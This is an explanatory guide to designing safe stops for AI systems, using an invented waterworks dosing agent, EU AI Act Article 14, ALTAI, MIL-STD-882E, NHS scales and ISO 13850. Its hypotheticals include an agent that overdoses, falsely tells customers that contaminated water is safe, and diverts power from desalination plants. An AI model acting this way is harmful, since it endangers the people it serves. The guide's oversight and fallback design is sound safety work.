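# Stopping an AI system safely and finding out who was harmed

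## What a stop button for an AI system has to do

A stop is any deliberate interruption of a running AI system, whether a person or an automatic safeguard starts it. Factory machines have long had red emergency buttons, and European Union law will soon require a similar way to interrupt AI systems that could endanger people's health, safety or rights. An AI system is often harder to stop well than a machine because its effects spread into equipment, accounts, case files and other people's inboxes, and continue there after the software stops. Whoever builds the stop has to decide beforehand what condition it should leave all of these in. Somebody also has to find and help the people whom the failure affected before the system was stopped.

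In this invented example, whose numbers are also invented, a waterworks serves 60,000 people in 12 supply zones. An AI agent sets the disinfectant dose every minute, orders the chemicals and sends messages to customers. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks in several steps by using tools, accounts or equipment. Treated water takes 40 minutes to reach the first tap, and the waterworks normally receives 6 complaints a day about water quality.

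At 08:00 the agent starts to overdose the water with disinfectant. At 08:10 an operator notices and cuts the agent's power. If the dosing pump runs only while the agent instructs it, the overdosing stops at once, but so does all disinfection. Ten minutes of overdosed water is already in the pipes. With a steady flow, it reaches the first tap at 08:40, and from 08:50 the same tap delivers water with no disinfectant. A pump that holds the last instruction it received would be worse, because it would keep overdosing with nothing to correct it. Cutting the power also doesn't cancel a chemical order that the agent placed at 08:05. The designer of the stop has to work out what should happen at 08:10 instead of a simple power cut.

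### Three questions from the EU's expert group

In 2018 the European Commission set up an independent panel to advise it on trustworthy AI. Two years later this High-Level Expert Group on AI published *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, a long questionnaire with which an organisation can examine its own systems. Three of its questions, slightly reworded here, define the job:

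- Does the system have a "stop button", or a procedure to abort an operation safely when needed?
- Can the organisation detect and respond to adverse effects on the people who use the system and on the people it affects?
- Has the organisation defined how critical the consequences of faults or misuse could be, for example for people's physical safety?

The list is voluntary, and its makers state that they do not guarantee that a system which passes it is trustworthy. The list also sets no standard for a good answer, so the waterworks could answer "yes" to the stop question because of the power switch the operator used at 08:10.

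Other items on the list make that answer harder to defend. The High-Level Expert Group on AI also asks for tested fallback plans that cover errors from any source, and for procedures to trigger them. It asks whether the designers planned for a duplicate or parallel system, either another AI or a conventional one. A waterworks that took those items seriously would have another way to dose the water ready when the agent was switched off.

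### The basic terms

Several of these words have a looser meaning in everyday speech than they need here.

| Term | Meaning | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A source of possible harm | A pump that can deliver too much disinfectant |
| Fault | A defect or failure in the system, its data or its equipment | A sensor that reads too low, so that the agent raises the dose |
| Misuse | Use of the system for a purpose or in a way its maker did not intend, by mistake or on purpose | A manager switches to a chemical that the agent's maker never planned for |
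| Harm | Injury, damage or loss that actually occurs | A resident falls ill from the water |
| Severity | How bad a harm would be, kept apart from how likely it is | A brief stomach upset ranks below a stay in hospital |
| Safe state | A condition in which the system and what it controls can remain without unacceptable danger | The agent is off and the water is still fit to drink |
| Fallback | What does the work after a stop | A simple controller, or an operator who doses by hand |
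| Provider | In EU law, the body that supplies the AI system | The software company that sells the agent |
| Deployer | In EU law, the body that uses the AI system | The waterworks |
| Affected person | Anyone on whom the system's operation has an effect, whether or not that person uses it | A resident who drinks the water |

An adverse effect is harm to a person from the system's operation. The expert group calls an affected person a "subject". The distinction between subjects and users matters at the waterworks, where only a handful of operators use the agent but 60,000 people drink the water. Most of those people have probably never heard of the agent, so they cannot be expected to report that it has gone wrong.

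People often use "risk" to mean both severity and likelihood, which makes the two easy to confuse. Keeping them separate helps the designer avoid the common mistake of leaving a terrible outcome without a proper stop because nobody thinks it will happen.

### What the law requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's website, covers human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under paragraph 4(e), the people who oversee such a system must be able to intervene in its operation, or to interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

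An engineer can confirm that software has halted by looking at the software. To confirm that it has halted in a safe state, the engineer also has to know what the software was controlling, what that equipment does when instructions cease, and how long it can be left that way. Article 14 does not define a safe state, but it gives the purpose of oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Given that purpose, it makes little sense to read "safe state" as covering only the software. An agent that shuts down cleanly while untreated water flows to 12 zones has not reached a state that is safe for the people in them.

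Some processes are never safe to halt completely. People need treated water all day, for example, so something must keep dosing it when the AI system stops. Leaving such a process in a safe state therefore requires a fallback, which a power switch doesn't provide.

Article 14 also divides the work between the provider and the deployer. The provider must supply the system in a form that makes the stop possible, but can choose between measures built into the system and measures that the deployer puts in place. A software company knows how its agent shuts down but may know very little about the pipes, valves and pumps of a particular works. Neither organisation can define the safe state alone, and if the contract leaves the definition to "the other side", probably nobody will write it. The duty is also limited to what is "appropriate and proportionate", which gives a provider some room to argue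 for doing less. It concerns the people who oversee a system in use, and any power of an authority to order a stop is separate.

### When the duty applies

The stop duty was to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure such as water supply, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Machinery now follows its own regulation, to which the Commission must add corresponding requirements by 2 August 2028.

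Lawmakers said they postponed the rules mainly because the technical standards were late, as were the national authorities that are to enforce the rules. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. As of that update, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. A provider that wants to build a compliant stop today therefore has no harmonised standard on human oversight to work from. Waiting for one would be unwise, because the new dates apply regardless of when the standards appear, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), which also advises companies not to count on another postponement.

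Some older systems may never come under the duty. If the waterworks puts its agent into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only if the agent's design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A privately owned waterworks could therefore run an old agent for years without any duty under the Act to fit a proper stop.

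It is unclear whether the waterworks agent counts as high-risk. The high-risk list includes water supply, but only for "safety components". *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the European Commission's draft guidelines as narrow, because a system must meet every one of several conditions. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives two drinking-water examples that qualify, neither of which sets a dose: an AI pressure sensor and a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water.

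On a plain reading of the amended Act, the dosing agent is a safety component, though its provider might argue that it merely automates a routine task and saves chemicals. The Act excludes systems that serve only the non-safety side of automation or performance optimisation. But the European Parliament and Council added that a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if the exclusion would otherwise apply. A separate product that only ordered chemicals and sent messages to customers would probably not count as a safety component.

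In draft guidelines, the European Commission treats an AI system that optimises an electricity grid as out of scope where separate equipment handles the core safety functions. By analogy, a works with an independent device that blocks dangerous doses might claim that its agent is no longer a safety component and so needs no stop under the Act. The final guidelines may settle this. A careful deployer would want both the device and the stop, since the device does nothing about a mistaken order or a false message to customers.

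### Machines, decision services and agents

What counts as having stopped depends on the kind of system:

- A machine, such as a robot arm, has stopped when its movement has ceased and it cannot fall or drop its load.
- A decision service, such as a program that rules on benefit claims, has stopped when it issues no more rulings, though the earlier ones stay in force and new claimants need someone else to decide their cases.
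- An agent has stopped when it can start nothing new through any of its tools or accounts, and someone has dealt with its in-flight actions, meaning those it had ordered but not completed.

When an AI system makes decisions, stopping it is often a smaller part of the remedy than reversing the decisions it got wrong. A claimant whom the system wrongly refused last month mainly needs that refusal reversed. Article 14 of the EU AI Act separately requires that overseers be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output.

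The waterworks agent shares features with each of these systems. It controls a pump, makes decisions that affect people, and acts through accounts with suppliers and a channel to customers. A switch that holds the pump at a chosen rate will not recall an order from the supplier's warehouse or correct a message sent to several thousand phones.

### Why the questions belong together

The expert group's list puts stopping the system and detecting adverse effects under human oversight, but grading the consequences under technical robustness and safety. An organisation that divides the list among its departments could easily end up with three unrelated answers. The group sensibly recommends that people from several disciplines complete the list together.

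The more severe the possible harm, the stronger the stop must be. If the agent only wrote the works' newsletter, an employee who could pause outgoing mail during office hours would be enough. An agent that controls dosing needs a stop that works at any hour, does not depend on the agent's cooperation, and keeps treated water flowing. The law takes a similar approach in Article 14, which ties oversight to a system's risks, autonomy and setting. An organisation that has not graded the possible harms cannot justify saying that its oversight is proportionate.

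Stopping the agent has dangers of its own. Each time the works takes the agent off dosing, it relies on a fallback that may be less precise and that its staff may rarely use. A stop that triggers too easily could expose people to badly treated water more often than the agent's own failures would. The designer therefore has to grade and compare the severity of stopping and of carrying on, rather than fit the strongest possible stop to everything.

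A stop also depends on someone, or something, noticing the problem. The agent sets 1,440 doses a day, and no operator can sensibly approve each one. The High-Level Expert Group on AI says that human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable, and it wants more testing and stricter governance where people can exercise less oversight. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic institute, told Andrews in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea", when overseers may rely too heavily on a system's advice or distrust it when it is right. This is one researcher's judgement, given without measurements, but it fits the waterworks. If a faulty sensor reads too low, the operator's screen will show a normal dose while the agent overdoses, and the first sign of trouble may be a customer complaint.

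Even a perfect stop does not undo what the system did earlier. If the operator had switched at 08:10 to a fallback that dosed correctly from then on, the water overdosed in the previous ten minutes would still be travelling towards the taps. The works would have half an hour to divert it or warn people before anyone could drink it. If the operator had noticed only at 09:00, people would have been drinking it for 20 minutes, and the works would have to find them, help them and, if the law counts the event as a serious incident, report it. The works would again use the severity grade, this time to decide how hard to look and whom to look for first.

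Some harm occurs while a system is working as intended, so no one sees a reason to press the stop button. The High-Level Expert Group on AI asks for means of redress that can detect and rectify "the wrong decisions taken by a perfectly functioning system". For example, a benefits program may apply its rules exactly as its makers intended and still refuse people who are entitled to the money. An alarm would have no fault to detect, and those people will be found only if someone checks what happened to the claimants.

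## Grading possible harm to people, the environment and organisations

Worse harm calls for a stronger stop, so the designer starts by listing and grading the possible harms. A team that skips the list will probably protect against only the failure it thought of first. At the waterworks that would be the overdose, and nobody would ask what the agent could do with its supplier account.

A single failure can harm people, the environment or organisations, or all three. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) groups harms similarly in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). Its "people" group includes both harm to one person's safety or livelihood and discrimination against a community. Its "ecosystem" group includes harm to supply chains and the financial system as well as the natural environment.

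### The order of work

1. List everything the system can do.
2. For each function, list the faults and the foreseeable misuse that could make it harmful.
3. For each fault or misuse, describe the worst credible harm to people, to the environment and to organisations.
4. Give each of those harms a severity level, without yet asking how likely it is.
5. Take the worst of the three levels as the overall level.
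6. Work out from that level, and from how much control the software has, how strong the stop must be.

The list of functions should cover what the agent can do as well as what it is supposed to do. If the supplier would accept an order from the agent's account for a different chemical, that order belongs on the list, even though nobody has asked the agent to place one.

Engineers can look for the faults using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a set of US defence slides, recommends it for evaluating AI systems. The engineers define the purpose of the analysis, map what controls what, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how each could happen. At the waterworks, unsafe actions include adding too much disinfectant, too little or none, and adding the right dose too late.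 A dose can also be wrong because the agent calculated it for a different chemical from the one in the tank. No component has failed in that case, so checking for broken parts would not reveal the problem.

Designers rarely see the ways people misuse their systems, so operators are the people to ask about shortcuts. The list should also include deliberate sabotage.

Physical limits should set the "worst credible" harm, such as the pump's maximum rate, the litres in the tank and the number of phones on the customer list. The estimate should not rely on someone noticing before the harm gets that far, because that assumes the stop works. A designer who lets the planned stop lower the severity grade will then use the lower grade to justify a weaker stop.

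### A severity scale from the military

The best-known scale for grading harm comes from weapons and vehicle safety. The US Department of Defense's standard *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, has four severity categories. A harm belongs in a category if it meets any one of the criteria in that category's row.

| Category | People | Environment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
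| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or occupational illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal (3) | Injury or occupational illness that costs one or more work days | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible (4) | Injury or occupational illness that costs no work days | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

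The scale already bases the grade on whichever target suffers the worst harm, whether people, the environment or organisations. For example, a spill that injures nobody but does irreversible and significant damage to a river is Catastrophic.

Some of the wording suits soldiers and factory staff better than the public. A retired resident who spends a day in bed has lost no work day, so a literal reader would call the illness Negligible. A waterworks should count any day on which a person cannot do their normal activities. The Department of Defense also defines a "mishap" as unintentional harm, except that environmental damage counts even when it results from a planned event. Deliberate poisoning of the water by an operator therefore falls outside the definition, but the severity levels work just as well for that case.

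These thresholds come from the 2012 text. The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is an amended edition. In *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, the officials DeLuca and Vega (2024) describe its additions, mainly a definition of civilian harm in military operations that extends to essential services. They also report, in *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. A further revision may follow. A contract that cites the standard should name the edition.

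The standard also shows why designers should consider likelihood only after grading severity. Its matrix combines severity with probability to give a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. A Catastrophic harm that engineers judge Improbable, which generally means a chance of less than one in a million, is rated Medium. A Negligible harm that happens all the time gets the same rating. A designer who looked only at the risk level would give a possible death and a recurring scratch the same stop. Likelihood is still useful afterwards, for example in deciding which hazard to deal with first.

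### How much control the software has

For software, the Department of Defense considers how much control the software has over equipment that could do harm, instead of relying on severity and probability alone. It explains that engineers cannot estimate the reliability of software as they do for hardware, and that past data are no basis for estimating the probability that a single software function will fail. The table below gives simplified versions of the five control categories and the index number for each category at each severity level.

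| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, with no planned way for anyone or anything else to detect a problem and intervene safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such equipment, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene; or shows information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
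| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent protections against each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator need not act on it to avoid harm | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls such equipment nor supplies safety-significant information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

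The index sets the minimum amount of checking, and a lower number means more of it:

- Index 1 requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as in-depth safety testing.
- Index 2 drops the analysis of the code.
- Index 3 also drops the analysis of the design.
- Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing.
- Index 5 requires nothing further once safety engineers have confirmed that the software has no bearing on safety.

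If the waterworks agent controls the pump and nothing else checks the water, the agent is in category 1. Adding an independent device that measures the water as it leaves the works, and can intervene before the water reaches the first tap 40 minutes away, moves the agent into category 2. This improves the index from 1 to 2 if the worst overdose is Critical, but leaves it at 1 if the worst overdose could kill. For a potentially fatal overdose, the index reaches 2 only when someone or something else has to complete the agent's commands and several independent protections cover each hazard.

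The severity is the same in all of these cases, because the dose would be just as dangerous if it reached a tap. An independent stop reduces how much depends on the agent. A new safety device should therefore change the control category but not the severity grade, which gives the designer a practical reason to keep the two grades separate.

Index 1 is hard to apply to an AI agent. Reading the code of a conventional dosing program can show what dose it will choose. But if the agent runs on a large language model, its choices depend mostly on numbers learned in training, and reading the surrounding code reveals little about how it chooses. If the index 1 work is incomplete, the standard requires the contribution to risk to be recorded as High. The manager then decides whether to pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk. For an AI agent, paying for more work may still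 not give enough confidence, and the works would probably do more good by spending the money on independent protection.

The categories also fit messages to customers badly. The Department of Defense wrote them for software that commands hardware or informs an operator, and a customer reading a message on a phone is not an operator. Category 5 is still wrong, because a message telling people their water is safe is safety-significant information. If the agent sends such messages without review and people drink the water because of them, category 2 seems the closest match.

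### Counting the people affected

NHS England's safety standard for makers of health IT, *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), known as DCB0129, requires them to manage clinical risk, document their safety work and appoint a clinical safety officer. One severity scale used in the NHS appears in a safety report published with the NHS's *Core Information Standard*. The scale has five grades and distinguishes harm to one patient from harm to several.

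| Harm | One patient | Several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Death; permanent life-changing incapacity; severe injury with no recovery expected in the short term | Major | Catastrophic |
| Severe injury with recovery expected in the short term; severe psychological trauma | Considerable | Major |
| Minor injury with no recovery expected in the short term; significant psychological trauma | Significant | Considerable |
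| Minor injury with recovery expected in the short term; minor psychological upset; inconvenience | Minor | Significant |

The scale always grades harm to several patients one step higher than the same harm to one patient. It also includes psychological harm, which the military table omits. But it covers only patients, not environmental damage or financial loss, so a waterworks could not use it alone.

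The two scales share words that mean different things. A single death is Catastrophic in the military table but only Major in the NHS one. If a software provider grades its product on one scale and the deployer reads the result on the other, they may wrongly believe they agree. The contract should specify which scale applies and include the table.

### Harm without injury

A program that wrongly refuses a benefit claim causes no physical injury, so the military table would count the refusal mainly as a small financial loss. A claimant who cannot pay the rent would consider the harm more serious.

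Human rights practice has better criteria for grading severity. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), voluntary guidance on assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, breaks severity down into scale, scope and reversibility. It credits this definition to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, among others.

*Scale* is how serious the harm would be for the person who suffers it. The assessor asks who would suffer most and why. For example, a claimant with savings could get by after a refusal that may leave another without food.

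*Scope* covers how many people the harm would reach, for how long, and what share of a particular group it would reach. Including that share lets the severity grade reflect discrimination. Suppose a program wrongly refuses 200 of 10,000 claims, an error rate of 2 per cent. If 150 of those refusals fall on a minority of 500 claimants, the error rate is 30 per cent for that group and about half a per cent for the other 9,500 claimants. An assessor who looked only at the overall rate would grade this harm far too low.

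*Reversibility* is how fully the person can return to their earlier situation, and how much effort that would take. It depends heavily on how long the system runs before it is stopped. If the agency corrects a refusal within a week, the claimant may only have had a difficult week, but after three months the claimant may have lost a home that back payment won't restore. For slow harms like this, the assessor should grade the situation as it would be when someone could realistically be expected to notice.

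The Council of Europe leaves it to users to decide how to combine the three answers, which is reasonable for guidance that has to cover everything from policing to schools. A deployer needs something firmer, or two assessors will reach different grades for the same harm. One workable set of definitions, matched to the four military categories, would be:

- Catastrophic: a loss the person cannot recover from, such as a long wrongful imprisonment.
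- Critical: a serious loss that takes months or outside help to repair, such as an eviction or severe psychological trauma.
- Marginal: distress or loss that ends once the organisation corrects its mistake and pays what it owes.
- Negligible: inconvenience.

The grade then goes up one level if the harm would reach more than 1 per cent of the people served, or would fall mainly on a vulnerable group. The number of people affected should not by itself raise a harm to Catastrophic. The 1 per cent threshold is arbitrary, and another organisation could justify a different one. The exact figure matters less than writing the rule down before an incident, when nobody has a reason to want a low grade. Two people should grade each harm separately and compare their answers, because a disagreement usually means that the definitions are too vague.

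### Names for harm that has already happened

Severity levels grade what could happen. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines terms for events that have happened in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or similar legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A serious AI incident involves a death or serious harm of one of these kinds. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources.

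If contaminated water killed one resident, the event would be a serious incident. It could become a disaster if the whole town lost its drinking water and the works and the local authorities could not supply enough by other means. The definitions do not quantify "serious", so an organisation needs its own scale to apply them consistently. The EU AI Act has a separate definition of a serious incident, which determines what a provider must report.

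### Where the grades can mislead

Severity scales handle large numbers of small harms badly. If all 60,000 residents had an upset stomach for a day, that would be a minor injury to several patients on the NHS scale, graded Significant, the same as if only two people were ill. One resident with a severe injury who recovers within a few days would be graded Considerable, one grade higher than the whole town's illness, and few people would accept that ranking.

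The military table's money column gives part of the answer, because the Department of Defense counts the cost of injury and illness as monetary loss, along with repairs, clean-up and known fines. If the 60,000 illnesses cost an average of $167 each in treatment and lost earnings, the total would pass $10 million and the harm would be Catastrophic. An average of $17 would make it Critical. But this method gives an illness less weight when the patient earns less, so it is a poor substitute for counting people directly. The Council of Europe suggests that any method of combining the variables may take account of both grave harm to a few people and mild harm to many. The 1 per cent rule above is a crude way of doing that.

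Philosophers disagree about whether any number of stomach upsets could be worse than a death. The designer of a stop doesn't have to settle the question, because the grade only determines how well to protect against each harm, and the works can protect against both.

Grading financial loss in the same row as death causes a different problem. A manager with one budget and two Catastrophic hazards could easily treat a wrecked pumping station and a dead customer as equals, even though the military table does not value a life at $10 million. The money thresholds also become outdated, unlike the injury criteria, and the Department of Defense raised them in the 2012 edition. They suit a large military budget, and a loss of $900,000 that is only Marginal in the table could ruin a small utility. The standard allows tailored definitions with formal approval, and a waterworks should set its own figures.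 It should also record which target produced the overall grade, so that anyone choosing between two hazards can see where lives are at stake.

The most technical objection is that these methods were developed for hardware. Pumps wear out at rates that engineers can measure, and a spare pump helps because both are unlikely to break at the same time. Software tends to fail when a particular set of conditions arises, rather than from wear, so a second copy will usually fail in the same way at the same time. A backup agent built on the same AI model therefore gives much less protection than a second pump would.

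MIL-STD-882E partly meets this objection by replacing the probability of software failure with the software's degree of control. Slides from a 2018 conference of the NDIA, a US defence industry association, describe another conservative practice. Engineers who draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident, typically set the probability of software failure to 1. They assume that the software will fail and check whether the remaining protections are enough. The designer of a stop should make the same assumption about the agent. The assumption doesn't specify how the software will fail, so the search for unsafe control actions has to come first.

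The older standards do not fully cover AI. According to slides from a 2023 NDIA conference, MIL-STD-882E had no guidance on AI or machine learning. Patient Safety Learning's *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025), an opinion piece, argues that the NHS standards assume predictable software with fixed logic. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that AI brings new risks which the current standards do not adequately address. NHS England was taking views on a revision until 11 September 2026.

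The main weakness is in predicting and testing how an AI system will behave. The severity scales are more reliable, because an overdose causes the same injury whether an AI agent or a stuck valve is responsible. However, an update or a new account can give an AI system new abilities, and each of these can add a harm that nobody has graded. The works should therefore repeat the grading whenever the agent's model, tools or permissions change.

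### From the grade to the stop

Neither the military nor the health scale matches its grades to types of stop. The Department of Defense's ranking of protections comes closest. It puts designing out the hazard first, then changing the design to make the harm less severe or less likely. Engineered safety devices are third, warning devices fourth, and signs, procedures, training and protective equipment last. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, the standard advises against relying on that last group alone.

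A note telling the night operator to switch off the agent if the dose looks wrong is a procedure. By this reasoning, it is too weak for any failure that could kill someone or put three people in hospital. The works could adopt the following minimums:

| Overall level | Minimum stop |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Equipment separate from the agent stops the function automatically; a person can also stop it at any hour; a fallback is always ready |
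| Critical | Equipment separate from the agent can stop the function at any hour, and does so automatically if the harm could arrive before a person reacts; a fallback is ready before the harm arrives |
| Marginal | An alarm alerts a person on duty, who can stop the function |
| Negligible | Staff can pause the function with its ordinary controls during working hours |

The control category can raise these minimums but should not lower them. A Marginal function in category 1, where nothing else can intervene, may need to be treated as Critical. Testing should determine how reliable the separate equipment has to be.

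### The waterworks, graded

The works now grades each of three events twice, once as a fault and once as misuse. It uses the military categories, with the definitions above for harm without injury. The events, effects and sums are invented, and the grades depend on them.

| Event | People | Environment | Organisations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdose, fault: a sensor reads too low and the agent raises the dose to the pump's limit | Critical: several people in hospital, all of whom recover | Negligible | Critical: $3 million | **Critical** |
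| Overdose, misuse: a manager fills the tank with a stronger chemical that the agent's maker never planned for | Catastrophic: a death | Marginal: moderate damage where wastewater enters the river | Catastrophic: $12 million | **Catastrophic** |
| River discharge, fault: a stuck gauge shows an empty tank, the agent orders a full load, and the tank overflows into the river | Marginal: a driver misses a week's work with burns | Critical: fish die for several kilometres, and stocks take years to recover | Marginal: $800,000 | **Critical** |
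| River discharge, misuse: a manager has the agent buy extra chemical for a discount, and the two containers that don't fit in the store leak | Negligible | Marginal: moderate damage that soon clears | Negligible: $60,000 | **Marginal** |
| False message, fault: after a burst main, the agent misreads a laboratory result and tells customers that contaminated water is safe | Catastrophic: a death | Negligible | Critical: $4 million | **Catastrophic** |
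| False message, misuse: a manager has the agent threaten 2,000 customers in debt with disconnection the next day, which the works has no plan to carry out | Critical: distress and hurried borrowing | Negligible | Marginal: $500,000 | **Critical** |

The threats start as Marginal because an apology and repayment of the borrowing costs would remedy most of the harm. They rise to Critical because 2,000 people are more than 1 per cent of the 60,000 served. If the works had used only the military table, it would probably have graded the threats Marginal and left the message function with a weak stop.

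Each function's overall grade is the worst grade it receives. Dosing is Catastrophic because of the stronger chemical, which a team that listed only faults would have missed. Ordering is Critical. Messaging is also Catastrophic, even though the agent doesn't operate any equipment when it sends a text. A false all-clear can do as much harm as the danger it conceals, so messaging needs a stop as strong as the pump's. That could be a separate program that holds every message about water safety until a person releases it.

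A power cut that also stops disinfection is Catastrophic under the same grading, because a waterborne infection could kill someone. The overdose from the faulty sensor is only Critical, so cutting the power to stop it would expose the town to a worse harm.

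## Choosing the safe state and the kind of stop

Cutting the agent's power would leave the town without disinfected water, so the waterworks needs a stop that leaves it in a safer state. The designer can look for one by asking what would happen in the next minute, hour and day if each function halted now. The table gives the answers for a plain power cut. The numbers in the example are again invented, including the ten days' stock of chemicals.

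| Function | Next minute | Next hour | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing | The pump stops, and water with no disinfectant enters the pipes | That water reaches the first tap after 40 minutes | Most of the 12 zones are drinking it |
| Chemical orders | No new order goes out | No effect | No effect, because nine days' stock remains |
| Customer messages | No new message goes out | No effect on a normal day; after a burst main, customers get no warning | After a burst main, people may have been drinking contaminated water for hours |

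The safe state and the right kind of stop depend on what the waterworks is doing at the time. If the agent halts and the dosing pump keeps its daytime rate, then at three in the morning, when the town uses a third as much water, every litre would receive three times the intended dose. The designer should therefore reconsider both choices for each operating mode, such as night running, start-up, cleaning and an emergency elsewhere in the network.

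It is easy to overlook harm that continues after an AI system is stopped. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a scenario in which an AI agent diverts electricity away from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent would not restart the plants. Their capacity would take several days to return, and the population would have no other supply in the meantime. The scenario is hypothetical, but a bacterial bloom did shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in early September 2026.

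### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

- Category 0 is the immediate removal of power from the actuators, which are the motors and other parts that produce movement.
- Category 1 is a controlled stop with the power on, followed by removal of the power.
- Category 2 is a controlled stop with the power left on.

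An emergency stop may use category 0 or category 1. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, a manufacturer's glossary entry, designers may not use category 2 to stop a machine when there is danger. This is probably because a machine with its power on can start moving again if something else goes wrong. The EU's new Machinery Regulation allows a stop that leaves the power on for operational reasons, but the stopped condition must then be monitored and maintained.

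The choice between categories 0 and 1 depends on how the machine behaves without power. Category 0 suits a slow conveyor that friction halts almost at once. A heavy drum might spin for minutes after losing power, but its motor could brake it in seconds, so category 1 would be safer. An abrupt stop can also injure people, as an escalator's immediate emergency stop can. Perez describes a gentler "glide stop" for use when there is no emergency, which slows the steps over 60 inches (about 1.5 metres).

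The waterworks can fit these categories even though its dosing pump has to keep running after an emergency stop. The hazard is the agent's control of the pump, and the designer can cut that control without stopping disinfection. Machine designers make similar exceptions. In its guide to the older Machinery Directive, the European Commission explains that some components may need power after the machine has stopped, for example to prevent parts from falling. Where safety requires it, functions such as cooling and dust extraction must not stop at all.

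### The rules for an emergency stop

The main standard for emergency stops on machinery is ISO 13850, published as ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015). Its central rules are short:

- A single human action starts the stop.
- The stop is available at all times and overrides every other function in every operating mode, without impairing other protections such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people.
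- The stop lasts until someone deliberately resets it. Until then no start command works on whatever it stopped, and the reset itself does not restart the machine.
- The stop supplements other safeguards and does not replace them.

The ISO rule with the largest consequences for AI systems is a less familiar one, which requires a design in which the person deciding whether to press the button does not have to consider the consequences. An operator who knew that using the power switch at 08:10 would also end disinfection might well have hesitated, and one who didn't know would have caused the worse harm. Someone has to work out the consequences months earlier, so that pressing the button is always safer than leaving it alone. If pressing a switch is not always the safer choice, the switch should not be red or within easy reach.

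ISO 13850 does not apply to machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. A provider of an AI system that controls a continuous process has a weak case for claiming this exception if a fallback would make it safe to stop the AI, even if halting the process itself would be dangerous. Even when the exception is justified for a machine, the European Commission expects the normal stop control to be clearly visible, quick to reach and recognisable to people who do not know the machine.

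By default, each emergency stop covers the whole machine. ISO allows separate stops for separate sections when, for instance, stopping all the linked machinery would create new hazards. Under the conditions quoted in *ISO13850*, a guide to the standard by the switch manufacturer IDEC, people must be able to tell which section each button stops, and using one button must not increase the risk in any section or prevent another button from working. At the waterworks, the last two conditions rule out a dosing stop that also disables the only means of warning customers.

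The standard covers machinery, so it would apply to the dosing pump but not to an agent that only places orders and sends texts. Most of its rules still make sense for such an agent. The ban on start commands is especially useful, because a program that automatically restarts crashed software could otherwise restart a stopped agent within seconds.

### Sequenced shutdown

Some processes cannot be stopped safely in one step. A chemical plant may hold material that is hot, under pressure or partway through a reaction. As Perez explains, cutting the power or closing a valve then can cause a runaway reaction, excessive pressure or a release of toxic or flammable gas, which are the hazards the shutdown was meant to prevent. Engineers therefore plan the order of the steps in advance. In a simple case, operators would stop feeding in raw material, keep the cooling on until the reaction dies down,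 lower the pressure gradually, and only then switch off the plant.

Several layers of protection support the sequence. Operators respond to alarms first. If that isn't enough, a separate automatic system of sensors, logic and valves brings the plant to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Relief valves and physical containment provide protection if the automatic system fails. Engineers commonly design the automatic system so that losing power or signal also moves the plant towards its safe state, although Perez notes that this is industry practice rather than a requirement of the standard.

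The automatic layer also runs on software, which makes it vulnerable. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, designed to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An AI agent should therefore have no account, password or network route that lets it change the equipment that will take over from it. Otherwise the fault or attack that makes the stop necessary could also disable the fallback.

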